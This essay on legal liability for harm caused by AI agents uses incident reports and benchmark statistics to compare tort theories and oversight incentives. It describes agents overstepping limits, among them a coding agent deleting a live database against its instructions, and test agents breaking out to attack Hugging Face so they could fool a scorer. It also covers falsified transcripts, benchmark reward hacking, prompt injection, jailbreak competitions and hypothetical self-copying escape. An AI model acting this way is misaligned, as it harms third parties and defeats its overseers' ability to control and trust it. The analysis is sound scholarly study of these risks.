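Sebastian Heyneman's agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs to get him a speaking slot in Davos. The promise went against his original instructions, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. This was a fairly mild departure, because the agent was still trying to get him what he wanted. Andrew Lee, whose company built the tool, suggested letting a bot draft any number of emails but making it check with its user before sending one.

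In April 2026 an agent did more damage at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. During a routine task in a test copy of the company's system, the agent found mismatched login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups.

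Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's machine. This token opened the whole account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but when a program sent the same command directly, it took effect immediately. Railway has since added a delay for direct commands too. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all the data, whereas TechRepublic reports that PocketOS had to rely on a three-month-old backup.

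Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but in Abdelwahab's account it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The rental firms that lost their software would probably claim under their contracts with PocketOS. If one of them sued in tort instead, PocketOS could hardly argue that the agent had stopped working for it, because the agent was doing its job in a forbidden way, like the bakery's driver when she looks at her phone.

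Similar accidents have happened to individuals. The Star reports that Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an agent to organise her email and found it deleting thousands of messages. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### A different goal

In February 2026, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. This case is harder to classify. If the agent was trying to pressure him into accepting the code, it chose a terrible method for its assigned goal. If it was retaliating, it was pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

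Yao treats the case as mixed and divides it into stages. The operator set a lawful goal and left the methods to the agent. The agent then wrote a post that had no basis in the operator's instructions, and finally published it without asking anyone. Yao thinks a court should classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident, because an agent may go from doing its job to doing something else entirely during the same incident.

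Yao's clearest example of a changed goal is a companion chatbot, in a scenario drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies. Over many conversations with a vulnerable user, the chatbot gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although the user never asked it to. Yao finds no connection between this encouragement and the purpose of the conversation.

### A breakout during testing

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

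The agents were meant to work in isolation. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

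OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there was no separate user to share the blame. California sued it over the attack in November 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to similar incidents in its own tests and in those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In each, an AI system that had been asked only to complete a cybersecurity test did things outside the test that nobody had approved. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

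### Capture by an outsider

An AI agent reads text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions. Suppose the letting agency's rent-collecting agent opens an email from someone posing as a tenant. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the bank details of everyone in the building to a certain address, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's email as much the same kind of text, and can treat instructions in the email as the principal's.

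Gray Swan (2025), a security company, describes a month-long competition in which members of the public made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to misbehave. About 62,000 attempts, or roughly one in thirty, succeeded. In a competition the company held in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least. Gray Swan's competitions also cover jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, so the figures do not measure prompt injection alone.

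Even a 0.3 per cent success rate is not very reassuring, since a fraudster can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of working, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice and block a flood of strange emails. But a business whose agent handles thousands of messages from strangers should expect some to be attacks.

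### How often do agents depart from their tasks?

Under the enterprise-risk theory, it matters whether departures are isolated or a regular feature of using agents. The best recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its point, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

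| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures should not be read as accident rates. A letting agency that runs 10,000 tasks a year on GPT-6.2 Astra could see a very different number of departures from 80, because its tasks may offer far fewer or far more temptations than Gray Swan's. The company does not publish its scenarios, to keep them out of training data, so others can't easily judge how closely they resemble ordinary work. Cheating may also hurt no one outside the business, as when an agent fakes a test result and its own user discovers it. The PocketOS agent might not count as a cheat in the everyday sense, since it seems to have been trying to fix the problem.

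Measured rates of cheating also vary widely with the test and the counting method. An audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of passing runs. UK AISI counts anything outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating. It calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

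Agents that work in teams may behave worse than agents tested alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A deployer that relied on a low cheating rate for single agents could therefore badly underestimate cheating in a team.

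The exact rates matter less for the law than two fairly clear facts. Agents depart from their tasks often enough, across enough models and tests, that a business using them on a large scale should expect some departures. The choice of model also makes a big difference, since the model at the bottom of the table cheated nearly eighty times as much as the one at the top. A deployer that ignored published results like these might be directly liable for careless selection.

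### An agent with no purposes of its own

The purpose test, which most American courts use, depends on the employee having a life outside work. An AI agent has no such life, and no interests that the law recognises. As Huberman puts it, a machine's ultimate goals are not its own, because human designers program them to advance human interests.

A court could draw either of two opposite conclusions from this. It might reason that an agent with nobody else to serve always serves its principal, so the principal is never released. Or it might ask whether the act could have served the principal's purposes, as the Maine judges did when they decided that a racial slur was too remote from a restaurant's interests. On that approach, the operator of the blogging agent would probably escape liability, since he gained nothing from an attack on a volunteer programmer. This seems perverse, because a more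 bizarre malfunction would give the operator a better defence, and people who use unreliable software would be better protected the less reliable it was.

Defenders of the test might say that software can have purposes in the relevant sense. Gervais and Nay would judge an agent's intentions by its behaviour, and a court could judge its purposes the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a passing score for days. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks, to gather information for the others. Most people would readily say that a group of employees who behaved this way had a purpose of their own.

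The case for releasing the principal is weaker with an AI agent than with an employee. Andrew Skelton, who leaked his colleagues' payroll data, could be sued and sent to prison. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so if a court releases the principal because the software was pursuing its own ends, the victim cannot recover from the agent instead. A purpose the agent acquired in training might, however, be a reason to hold the developer liable, as Yao argues.

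### Yao's "computational frolic"

Yao thinks the distinction between detours and frolics can be adapted to software. An agent is on a "computational frolic" when it changes its goals or takes actions that no human authorised, without checking with its user. The user is then not liable, just as an employer is not liable for an employee on a frolic. Yao would instead hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, because the agent could abandon the user's plan and had no mechanism to make it check first.

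Courts would need to tell a frolic from a bad method. Yao would have them examine the harmful step in the agent's log, the timed record of its instructions, reasoning and actions, and ask four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step, in the ordinary sense in which means lead to ends?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
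- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect a third party?

Whether the agent was on a frolic depends mostly on whether a chain connects the goal to the step it took. If there is one, the agent used a bad method, and Yao treats its user like a contractor's client. If there is none, or if the agent was pursuing a new final aim that no human had been asked about, it was on a frolic. Crossing a high-risk boundary does not settle whether the agent used a bad method or was on a frolic, but it means the agent should have asked first.

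The PocketOS case is fairly easy to classify as a bad method of pursuing a task that a human had set. The agent deleted the volume to clear an obstacle to the task. Its instructions forbade the deletion, although its token made it possible. The agent could not undo the deletion, and nobody had confirmed it. The heating agent that turned off the boiler to save fuel also used a bad method, but it had permission to turn the boiler off.

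Yao's rule may give a stranger result for the attack on Hugging Face, treating a raid on another company as a bad method rather than a frolic. The agents attacked to learn about the scorer, and they wanted to learn about the scorer to pass the assigned test, so the break-in seems connected to that test. A trainee who burgles an examiner's office to pass a test her employer set also has a reason connected with her work, but a court might well call the burglary her own affair. One could answer that the agents' goal was to solve hacking tasks, not to get a passing score, in which case fooling the scorer was a new aim. The classification then depends on how the court describes the goal, much as the result under the enterprise-risk theory depends on how the court describes the enterprise.

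Whether an agent used a bad method or went on a frolic makes little difference to its user. The user is generally not liable for a bad method unless he controlled or knowingly approved it, and is not liable for a frolic at all. The distinction matters more to the developer, which is strictly liable for a frolic but may be liable for a bad method only if it failed to limit what the agent could do.

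Yao's main example of a frolic, the chatbot case, also makes the release look more attractive than it is, because the user is the victim. Nobody would want to hold him liable, and releasing him leaves no one worse off. Suppose instead that a letting agency's website chatbot drifts, over a long conversation, into encouraging a distressed tenant to harm herself. The agency chose the chatbot, offered it to strangers and saved the cost of a receptionist. It is much less obvious that the agency should escape liability just because the chatbot's behaviour had nothing to do with rent.

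The tenant would then have to rely on the developer, which Yao would hold liable because the design lacked a way to keep the agent on task. But Yao asks only for checks in proportion to the risk and accepts that they will be imperfect, so an agent could depart from its task even if its developer had included every check Yao recommends. It is unclear whether such a design would be defective. If it would not, the tenant recovers nothing, although the chatbot plainly did wrong. Yao admits that the framework identifies who should be responsible but does not ensure that victims are paid.

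### Can a court trust the log?

The sorting rule also depends on reliable logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue drawn partly from METR's own tests, gives some evidence that logs are reliable. It contains 25 incidents that combine overreach with deception, but none in which an agent effectively erased evidence from its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. In the Hugging Face investigation, however, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

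Yao anticipates missing and self-serving logs, mainly because the company that keeps them may be the one facing a claim. A court could hold the gaps against whoever controlled the logging, or make that party prove its case. Yao also wants logs to show any tampering, so a log that the agent could alter undetected might itself be evidence of bad design. These rules are sensible for a dispute between a user and a developer, but the dispute will still be expensive. The shopkeeper with the ruined stock would have to pay an expert to read the heating agent's log before she knew whom to sue.

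An honest log can also mislead. Agents often record reasons as they work, and a model that writes well can connect almost any step to almost any goal. If the blogging agent had noted that public criticism might persuade the maintainer to reconsider, Yao's chain would be complete, even though the attack on the maintainer would have been the same.

### Huberman's scope of deployment

Huberman would hold deployers liable for tortious harm that machines cause "in the course of deployment". The phrase is modelled on the course of employment but leaves out the employee's private life. A court would ask what work the deployer gave the machine and whether the machine caused the harm while doing that work.

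Huberman differs from Yao mainly in how he treats unforeseen behavior. Yao treats an agent's unforeseen change of course as a reason to release the person using it. Huberman starts from the premise that these machines are "unpredictable by design", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Ryan Calo. People use the machines because they can choose their own methods and adapt to new circumstances. On that premise, a deployer who benefits from this ability has also accepted the risk that the machine will choose bad methods. Because the unpredictability is part of what was deployed, the deployer cannot rely on it to show that a harmful act was outside the deployment.

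Some people who use agents also see it this way. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an agent pay his parking tickets and text his friends, told the *New York Times* that anyone who has had human employees knows they make mistakes too.

Huberman would not hold deployers liable for every unexpected act of an AI agent. He still applies his reasonable-person test, and he doubts that using autonomous machines is abnormally dangerous, since they will probably be safer than people in some jobs.

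His approach handles the bad methods well, since the PocketOS agent was working on the company's own systems, on a task the company had set. It also covers the blogging agent more easily than the purpose test does, because the operator had deployed that agent to write and publish posts. But if deployment includes everything an agent does while it is switched on, the limit excludes almost nothing. Unlike a human employee, who goes home at the end of the day, an agent may run all night with access to email, a bank account and a web browser, and any of its acts might seem to belong to its deployment. The control and enterprise-risk theories can help to identify which ones do.

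### The departures compared

The table applies Yao's rule and the two theories to the departures described above. In the hypothetical letting agency case, the agent sends tenants' bank details to a fraudster. "Control" here means the right to control, including limits a principal can set in advance. Several entries are open to argument.

| Departure | Yao's rule | Control theory | Enterprise-risk theory |
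|---|---|---|---|
| Heyneman's agent agrees to a sponsorship | Bad method: he is released unless he approved it | Liable: he could have required approval for payments | Liable: unwanted commitments come with agents that negotiate |
| PocketOS's agent deletes the database | Bad method: depends on who failed to limit the agent | Liable: the company could have restricted its access | Liable: damage to data comes with agents that manage data |
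| The blogging agent attacks a maintainer | Mixed: depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave | Liable: he could have reviewed posts | Probably liable: hostile posts are a risk of unsupervised publishing |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Probably a bad method, but OpenAI is the developer anyway | Liable: OpenAI designed the agents and ran the test | Liable: testing agents on hacking tasks makes break-ins more likely |
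| The letting agency's agent obeys a fraudster | Probably a frolic: the agency is released | Probably liable: it could have limited what the agent may send | Liable: the agent's job is to read messages from strangers |

The two theories give the same result in every row, but for different reasons. Heyneman's case is the least natural fit because the organisers complained about a broken promise, which is mainly a matter for contract law. His liability in tort would be easier to picture if the agent had lied to someone.

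The control theory's case for liability depends on the principal's control being effective. Kouremetis told models to solve hacking tasks honestly and then added stronger warnings, including a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat that cheating would mean failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and the instructions made four of them cheat more often. Clear orders therefore prevent many departures but not all. If PocketOS is liable for breaches that its orders could not prevent, control does not fully explain why.

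Part of the answer is that giving orders is the weakest form of control. An agent can ignore an instruction not to delete anything, but it cannot delete a database it has no access to. If PocketOS's token had given access only to the part of the account the task required, the same bad decision would probably have done little harm. Under the control theory, principals can be required to limit access in this way, but the theory is harder to apply when the job itself requires the access. The letting agency, for example, cannot stop its agent from reading tenants' emails and still have it answer them.

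The enterprise-risk theory requires the harm to be typical, but does not require the principal to have had a better option. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a harder case if nothing like it had happened before. Now that several organisations have reported agents breaking out of tests, a company that runs such tests can hardly call the next breakout a freak accident. Hostile blog posts by agents are less well documented, so liability for them depends more on how the court describes the operator's activity.

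### Where would the enterprise-risk theory stop?

Judge Friendly said the Coast Guard would not have been liable if Lane had burned down a bar. Enterprise-risk theory needs a similar limit for AI agents, or the deployer will be liable for everything an agent does. Agents have no private life outside work, so the limit has to rest on some other distinction.

The case for releasing the principal is clearest when the agent is stolen. Suppose a criminal steals the login details for a letting agency's AI agent and uses it to send investment scams to strangers, who would have faced much the same risk without the agency. The agency is like a bakery whose van has been stolen. It might be directly liable for failing to secure the login details, but it isn't vicariously liable, because the criminal was never doing its work.

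This differs from the case of the fraudster's email, although an outsider gets his way in both. The agent that obeyed the email was still doing its job, handling the agency's correspondence, and it made the kind of mistake that people in that job make. A clerk who falls for a forged letter and posts out the tenants' bank details has been careless at work, and her employer cannot avoid liability by pointing out that a forger wrote the letter.

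It gets harder if the thief turns the stolen agent on the agency's own tenants. Say he uses it to write to them from the agency's address and tell them to pay their rent into a new account. With invented figures, a tenant's yearly chance of losing money to a fake rent demand might be 1 in 5,000 with the agency's system in existence and 1 in 50,000 without it. On Sykes's formula, the enterprise then accounts for 90 per cent of the risk:

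(1/5,000 − 1/50,000) ÷ (1/5,000) = 0.9

So causation alone would not release the agency. But vicarious liability makes a principal liable for those who act for it, and this fraudster was acting against the agency. It is probably better to release the agency from vicarious liability and consider whether its security was careless. Some tenants would then go uncompensated where the security was good, and someone who cares mainly about who created the risk could reasonably disagree.

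Unlike an employee, an AI agent can also be copied. If a former manager takes the agency's agent, with all its settings, and runs it for his own new business, he is responsible for what the copy does. He sets its tasks and keeps what it earns, so its mistakes are a risk of his business. The agency's only connection to those mistakes is that the copy came from its agent, which puts it in the same position as a firm that trained a driver who now works for somebody else.

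The case is much harder when an agent copies itself and no human is behind the copy. Suppose the rent-collecting agent copies itself to a server outside the agency, and the copy keeps sending demands and wrongly reports people for fraud. The agency gets no benefit from the copy and may have no means of stopping it, so the control theory offers little basis for holding the agency liable once the copy has left. But no new principal has taken the copy over, and it exists only because the agency put the original to work. If self-copying is a known risk of that kind of agent, the enterprise-risk theory would make the agency liable for harm from the copy, at least until somebody else adopts it. If self-copying is not a known risk, the first such escape from a letting agency might fall outside that theory. A company testing agents that have already broken out of tests would have a much weaker excuse.

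Some harm that an agent causes on duty has nothing to do with its deployment. Suppose a tenant asks the rent agent how to clean her oven, follows its bad advice and burns her hand. She might well have received the same answer from any free chatbot, so the business of collecting rent added almost nothing to the danger. The agency would have a fair claim to be released from liability. Its claim would be weaker if it had advertised the agent as a source of household advice, because giving such advice would then be part of its business.

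The person using the agent may also depart from the task. If a clerk stays late and uses the agency's agent to write lies about her former husband, the departure is hers, because she has private purposes and the software does not. Sykes would ask how much her job added to the danger, and it added very little if any chatbot would have served her as well. The answer would be different if she had used the agent to look up his rental history and published that, because she could not have got it from a chatbot at home.

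## Which theory leads principals to spend the right amount on oversight?

The same principal is often liable under both the control and enterprise-risk theories, but its incentives to supervise its agents can differ. A business that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them, but it will probably supervise less if that lets it escape liability.

Economists compare liability rules by assuming that each principal chooses whatever costs it least. Let x be a principal's yearly spending on oversight, and let H(x) be the harm it should expect its agent to do to outsiders, which falls as x rises. The best choice for society is the x that minimises x + H(x). Beyond that point, another dollar of oversight prevents less than a dollar of harm. The principal minimises x + L(x), where L(x) is the harm it expects to pay for. If it has to pay for all the harm, L(x) equals H(x), so its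 cheapest choice is also the best one for society. If it has to pay for only part, it may choose too little oversight.

In the model, a dollar is worth the same to a victim as to a business. The model therefore leaves out the argument that people who benefit from an activity should bear its losses, and tests only whether a rule keeps the total cost low.

### An agent with no money

Sykes explains that the choice between holding the employee or the employer liable matters mainly because many employees cannot pay for the harm they cause. In his example, a worker has $10,000 and a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. If only the worker is liable, he risks losing his $10,000. His employer could offer to cover him, but it would owe the victim the full $1 million if the harm occurred, an expected cost of $100,000. No worker would take a pay cut of that size to protect $10,000, so the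 two never make the bargain. The victim goes mostly unpaid, and the business looks more profitable than it is. Sykes adds that a business might even seek out penniless workers for its dangerous jobs.

Kraakman's (1998) review of the economic literature, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reports broad agreement that the more an agent's potential harm exceeds its assets, the stronger the case for vicarious liability. An AI agent is the extreme case because it owns nothing. It is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay a court's award. If only the agent were liable, nobody would pay damages, and the principal would not bear the cost indirectly through higher wages, because an AI agent earns none.

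Sykes's worry that employer liability can make employees less careful also disappears, because software has no fear of lawsuits for the rule to weaken.

*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) considers how an employer can get careful work out of someone. If the employer can see what the worker does, it can give instructions and check that he follows them. Otherwise, it has to reward good results and penalise bad ones, which works poorly when the worker has little to lose. A deployer can often record every step an AI agent takes but can't dock its pay, so it has to rely almost entirely on the limits, checks and records it is willing to pay for.

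### A letting agency chooses its oversight

The letting agency in the earlier example uses an AI agent to collect rent. The agent sometimes accuses the wrong person of fraud, leaks bank details or demands money that nobody owes. Under light oversight, the agency caps payments, has a person approve any accusation of fraud and checks a sample of messages. Under heavy oversight, staff read every message before the agent sends it. All the figures are invented.

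| Oversight | Yearly cost | Yearly harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Light | $150,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 |
| Heavy | $500,000 | $150,000 | $650,000 |

Light oversight is best for society. Moving from light to heavy would cost another $350,000 and prevent only $250,000 of harm.

The liability rule affects how much oversight the agency chooses. The next table shows the agency's own yearly cost for oversight and damages. It assumes that victims can prove their claims, that the agency can pay them, and that all the harm is both wrongful and characteristic of the business. The negligence row also assumes that a court would consider light oversight reasonable.

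| Rule | None | Light | Heavy | The agency's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $650,000 | Light |
| Exercised control | $0 | $550,000 | $650,000 | None |
| Right to control | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $650,000 | Light |
| Negligence | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 | Light |

The enterprise-risk rule can produce this result even if the agency expects to pay more or less than the full harm, within limits. If it expected to pay for only a fraction s of the harm, light oversight would cost it $150,000 + $400,000s and no oversight would cost it $1,000,000s, so light oversight would still be cheaper whenever s was above 25 per cent. Courts could also award up to 40 per cent more than the harm before the agency would switch to heavy oversight.

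Real businesses have more than three options, so smaller errors may matter. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model deployers of AI agents who can choose any amount of checking. In their model, deployers check less whenever they pay for less than the full harm they cause, and their checking approaches zero as their share of the cost does. They also point out that one deployer's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that others can use. This suggests that even full liability may lead to too little oversight, because a business pays for its own accidents but not for accidents elsewhere that its discoveries would have prevented.

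Full liability also fails if the principal is itself judgment-proof. Suppose the $1,000,000 of expected harm is a 10 per cent chance of a single $10 million disaster, which light oversight would reduce to 4 per cent. A firm worth $1 million can lose no more than that. Without oversight, it expects to lose $100,000 a year. With oversight, it expects to lose $190,000, made up of $40,000 in liability and the $150,000 it spends on oversight. It will therefore choose no oversight, even though a disaster would still do $10 million of harm to the victims.

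### Paying to avoid control

A rule based on exercised control produces the worst result in the table. The agency spends nothing on oversight and pays no damages, while outsiders suffer $1,000,000 of harm. Society is $450,000 worse off than it would be with light oversight, which is the cost of the autonomy paradox in this example.

With light oversight, the agency's total cost is $550,000 a year. Negligence claims for leaving the agent unsupervised would correct the rule's incentive only if the agency expected them to cost more than that. Victims would have to prove negligence for more than 55 per cent of the harm, which is unlikely if most businesses leave such agents unsupervised.

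The same problem exists with human workers. *Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod 2005) criticises the rule that makes organisations liable for employees but not for independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod argue that the rule discourages organisations from directly controlling the people who work for them, even when control would be an efficient way to prevent harm, and encourages them to hire judgment-proof contractors. Gabison and Xian assume, in their analysis of AI agents, that the principal exercises enough control to trigger vicarious liability. If control is expensive, principals have a reason to exercise less than that.

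A right-to-control rule removes that reason, unless the agency can buy an agent without an override. Suppose a developer offers such a sealed version, and a court decides that the agency has no right to control it. The agency's cost falls from $550,000 to nothing. To get the sealed version, the agency would accept a higher price or worse performance, up to a loss of $550,000 a year, even though that version does an extra $600,000 of harm.

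A court could respond by holding the developer liable for the sealed agent. The developer would have to add about $1,000,000 a year to its price, and the agency would go back to the version it can supervise. This works only if the developer can pay claims. A developer with few assets could keep its price low and go out of business after the first large claim. Arlen and MacLeod raise a similar concern about judgment-proof contractors.

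The enterprise-risk theory gives the agency no reason to buy the sealed version, because collecting rent is the agency's business, and it is liable for that business whether or not the agent has an off switch. But the agency could still limit its liability by having a subsidiary with almost no money run the agent. The theory therefore needs a remedy, such as treating the two companies as one enterprise or requiring insurance.

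### Who buys the monitor?

Suppose $120,000 of the $400,000 of harm remaining under light oversight comes from what a court would call frolics. The agent might, for example, stop chasing rent and start publishing tenants' debts to shame them. For $50,000 a year, the agency can add a monitor that detects frolics and stops the agent, cutting this harm to $20,000. The monitor prevents $100,000 of harm at a cost of $50,000, so society gains $50,000.

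| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to society | $550,000 | $500,000 |
| Agency's cost if liable for frolics | $550,000 | $500,000 |
| Agency's cost if released for frolics | $430,000 | $480,000 |

The agency buys the $50,000 monitor only if it is liable for frolics, because otherwise the monitor saves it nothing. Without that liability, it would probably keep its light oversight, which still protects it from other claims, but tenants would still suffer $100,000 a year in harm that the agency could have prevented for less.

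Employees on a frolic still face lawsuits, dismissal or prison, but AI agents do not. If the law releases the deployer from liability, someone else needs a reason to prevent the frolic.

Yao would give the developer that reason by making it strictly liable for frolics. If the developer can build an equally good monitor for $50,000, it will do so. But the agency may know better than the developer which messages are normal in its business and what data the agent needs. The developer could then offer a discount to customers who install a monitor themselves. Any discount between $50,000 and $100,000 would leave both companies better off, provided the developer could check that the monitor was running. Without such a deal, the agency has no reason to install one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economic analysis of accident law to warn that when several parties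 can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose may lead that party to do too little.

The enterprise-risk theory also frees principals from liability for some harm, such as a burn caused by the rent agent's advice on cleaning an oven. If a cheap filter would stop such advice, principals who aren't liable for the burn lose their reason to install it. Holding them liable only when they carelessly fail to prevent the harm, the solution Sykes prefers for employees, would restore that reason.

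### Should the agency use an agent at all?

Negligence did well in the table because it led the agency to choose light oversight, at a much lower cost to the agency than the enterprise-risk rule. The difference between the two rules appears when the agency decides whether to use the agent at all.

Suppose the deployment is worth $450,000 a year to the agency before counting oversight and harm. It should not go ahead, because oversight and harm together cost society at least $550,000, or $500,000 with the monitor. Under negligence, the agency would still deploy, because it would spend $150,000 on reasonable oversight, owe no damages and keep $300,000, while outsiders would lose $400,000. Even if the court also expected the agency to buy the monitor, the agency would keep $250,000. Under enterprise-risk liability, the agency would lose $100,000 a year, or $50,000 with the monitor, so it would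 drop the deployment.

Economists distinguish how much of a risky activity people do, which they call the activity level, from how carefully people do it. In theory, a court could find it careless to use an agent at all for work worth so little. But the court would have to know what the deployment was worth, and Sykes thinks courts can make such judgements only in exceptional cases. Under strict liability, the agency makes the calculation itself. It might keep using the agent for large landlords, where the work is worth more, and go back to clerks for the rest.

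Kraakman notes that when principals cannot monitor their agents, regulating the activity level is the only justification left for vicarious liability. If AI agents become too fast or complicated to supervise well, the control theory would offer little justification for liability, because more liability would not produce more effective control. Liability under the enterprise-risk theory would still make each business consider whether the agent was worth the harm.

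Vicarious liability only partly solves the activity-level problem if victims must prove that the agent behaved unreasonably, as Huberman proposes. Suppose $150,000 of the $400,000 in harm comes from acts that a reasonable person would also have done. The agency then pays $150,000 for oversight and $250,000 in damages, so the $450,000 deployment still goes ahead. According to Kraakman's review, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue for this reason that firms should be strictly liable for harm from their production even when their employees were not negligent.

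Victims can change their behaviour too. If they know they will receive full compensation, they have less reason to avoid risky dealings. Sykes points out that no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right reasons to limit their activities. This matters little when the rent agent wrongly accuses someone of fraud, because she can do little to avoid the accusation, but more when a company accepts large orders from strangers' AI agents without checking whether anyone authorised them.

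### What would a court count as reasonable?

Negligence also depends on the court choosing the right level of care. If the court wrongly required heavy oversight, the agency would comply, because heavy oversight with no damages costs $500,000, while light oversight with full damages costs $550,000. The agency would then waste money reading harmless messages. If the court excused agencies with no oversight because few competitors had any, the agency would stop supervising its agent.

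Choosing among measures that make wrongdoing harder takes detailed knowledge of the firm, which the firm has and a court usually lacks. Strict liability lets the firm use that knowledge. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, consider this one of the main advantages of strict liability for such measures. The advantage is probably larger for AI agents than for most activities, since a standard of care based on last year's agents may already be out of date.

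A business that can escape liability by acting reasonably also has an incentive to buy oversight that looks good to a court. Catalini and colleagues warn that when one AI system checks another, the two may share blind spots, so the checking can look better than it is. A cheap AI reviewer that misses most errors may still be a good purchase under negligence if a court accepts it as reasonable, but under strict liability it is worth buying only if it reduces harm by more than it costs.

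### Could strict liability stop useful deployments?

Strict liability is meant to deter deployments that do more harm than good, but it can also stop useful ones if the business pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose the rent agent is worth $700,000 a year, of which $200,000 goes to tenants who get quicker replies at no extra charge. Society would gain $150,000 after paying for light oversight and harm. But the agency receives only $500,000 and would have to spend $550,000 on oversight and harm, so it does not use the agent. Under negligence, it would use the agent and make a profit of $350,000.

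The objection is stronger for free tools, research and charities than for businesses that can raise their prices to reflect the benefit. Kraakman notes that the activity-level argument does not apply to cities and other public bodies that face no ordinary market, because it is unclear whether making them pay leads to too much activity or too little. A negligence-based rule may suit them better.

Uneven liability can also discourage a switch to something safer. Suppose the agency currently uses independent contractors who do $700,000 of harm a year, cannot pay for it and cost the agency no more than the AI agent would. The AI agent with light oversight would reduce the total to $550,000, but the agency would have to pay all of it. It now pays nothing for the harm, so it would have a good reason to keep the contractors. It would probably be better to make someone pay for the contractors' harm,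 but until that happens, imposing liability only for AI agents can make outsiders less safe.

### When records help the other side

The analysis so far has assumed that victims can always prove their claims. In practice, someone whose bank details reach a fraudster may not know which company leaked them, and the agency's own logs may be the best evidence. Arlen and Kraakman show how strict liability can then discourage oversight. They write mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, and use the example of a securities firm that could record its brokers' phone calls.

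In their illustration, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of discovering each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of discovery rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is better off without monitoring however large the fine is, and raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

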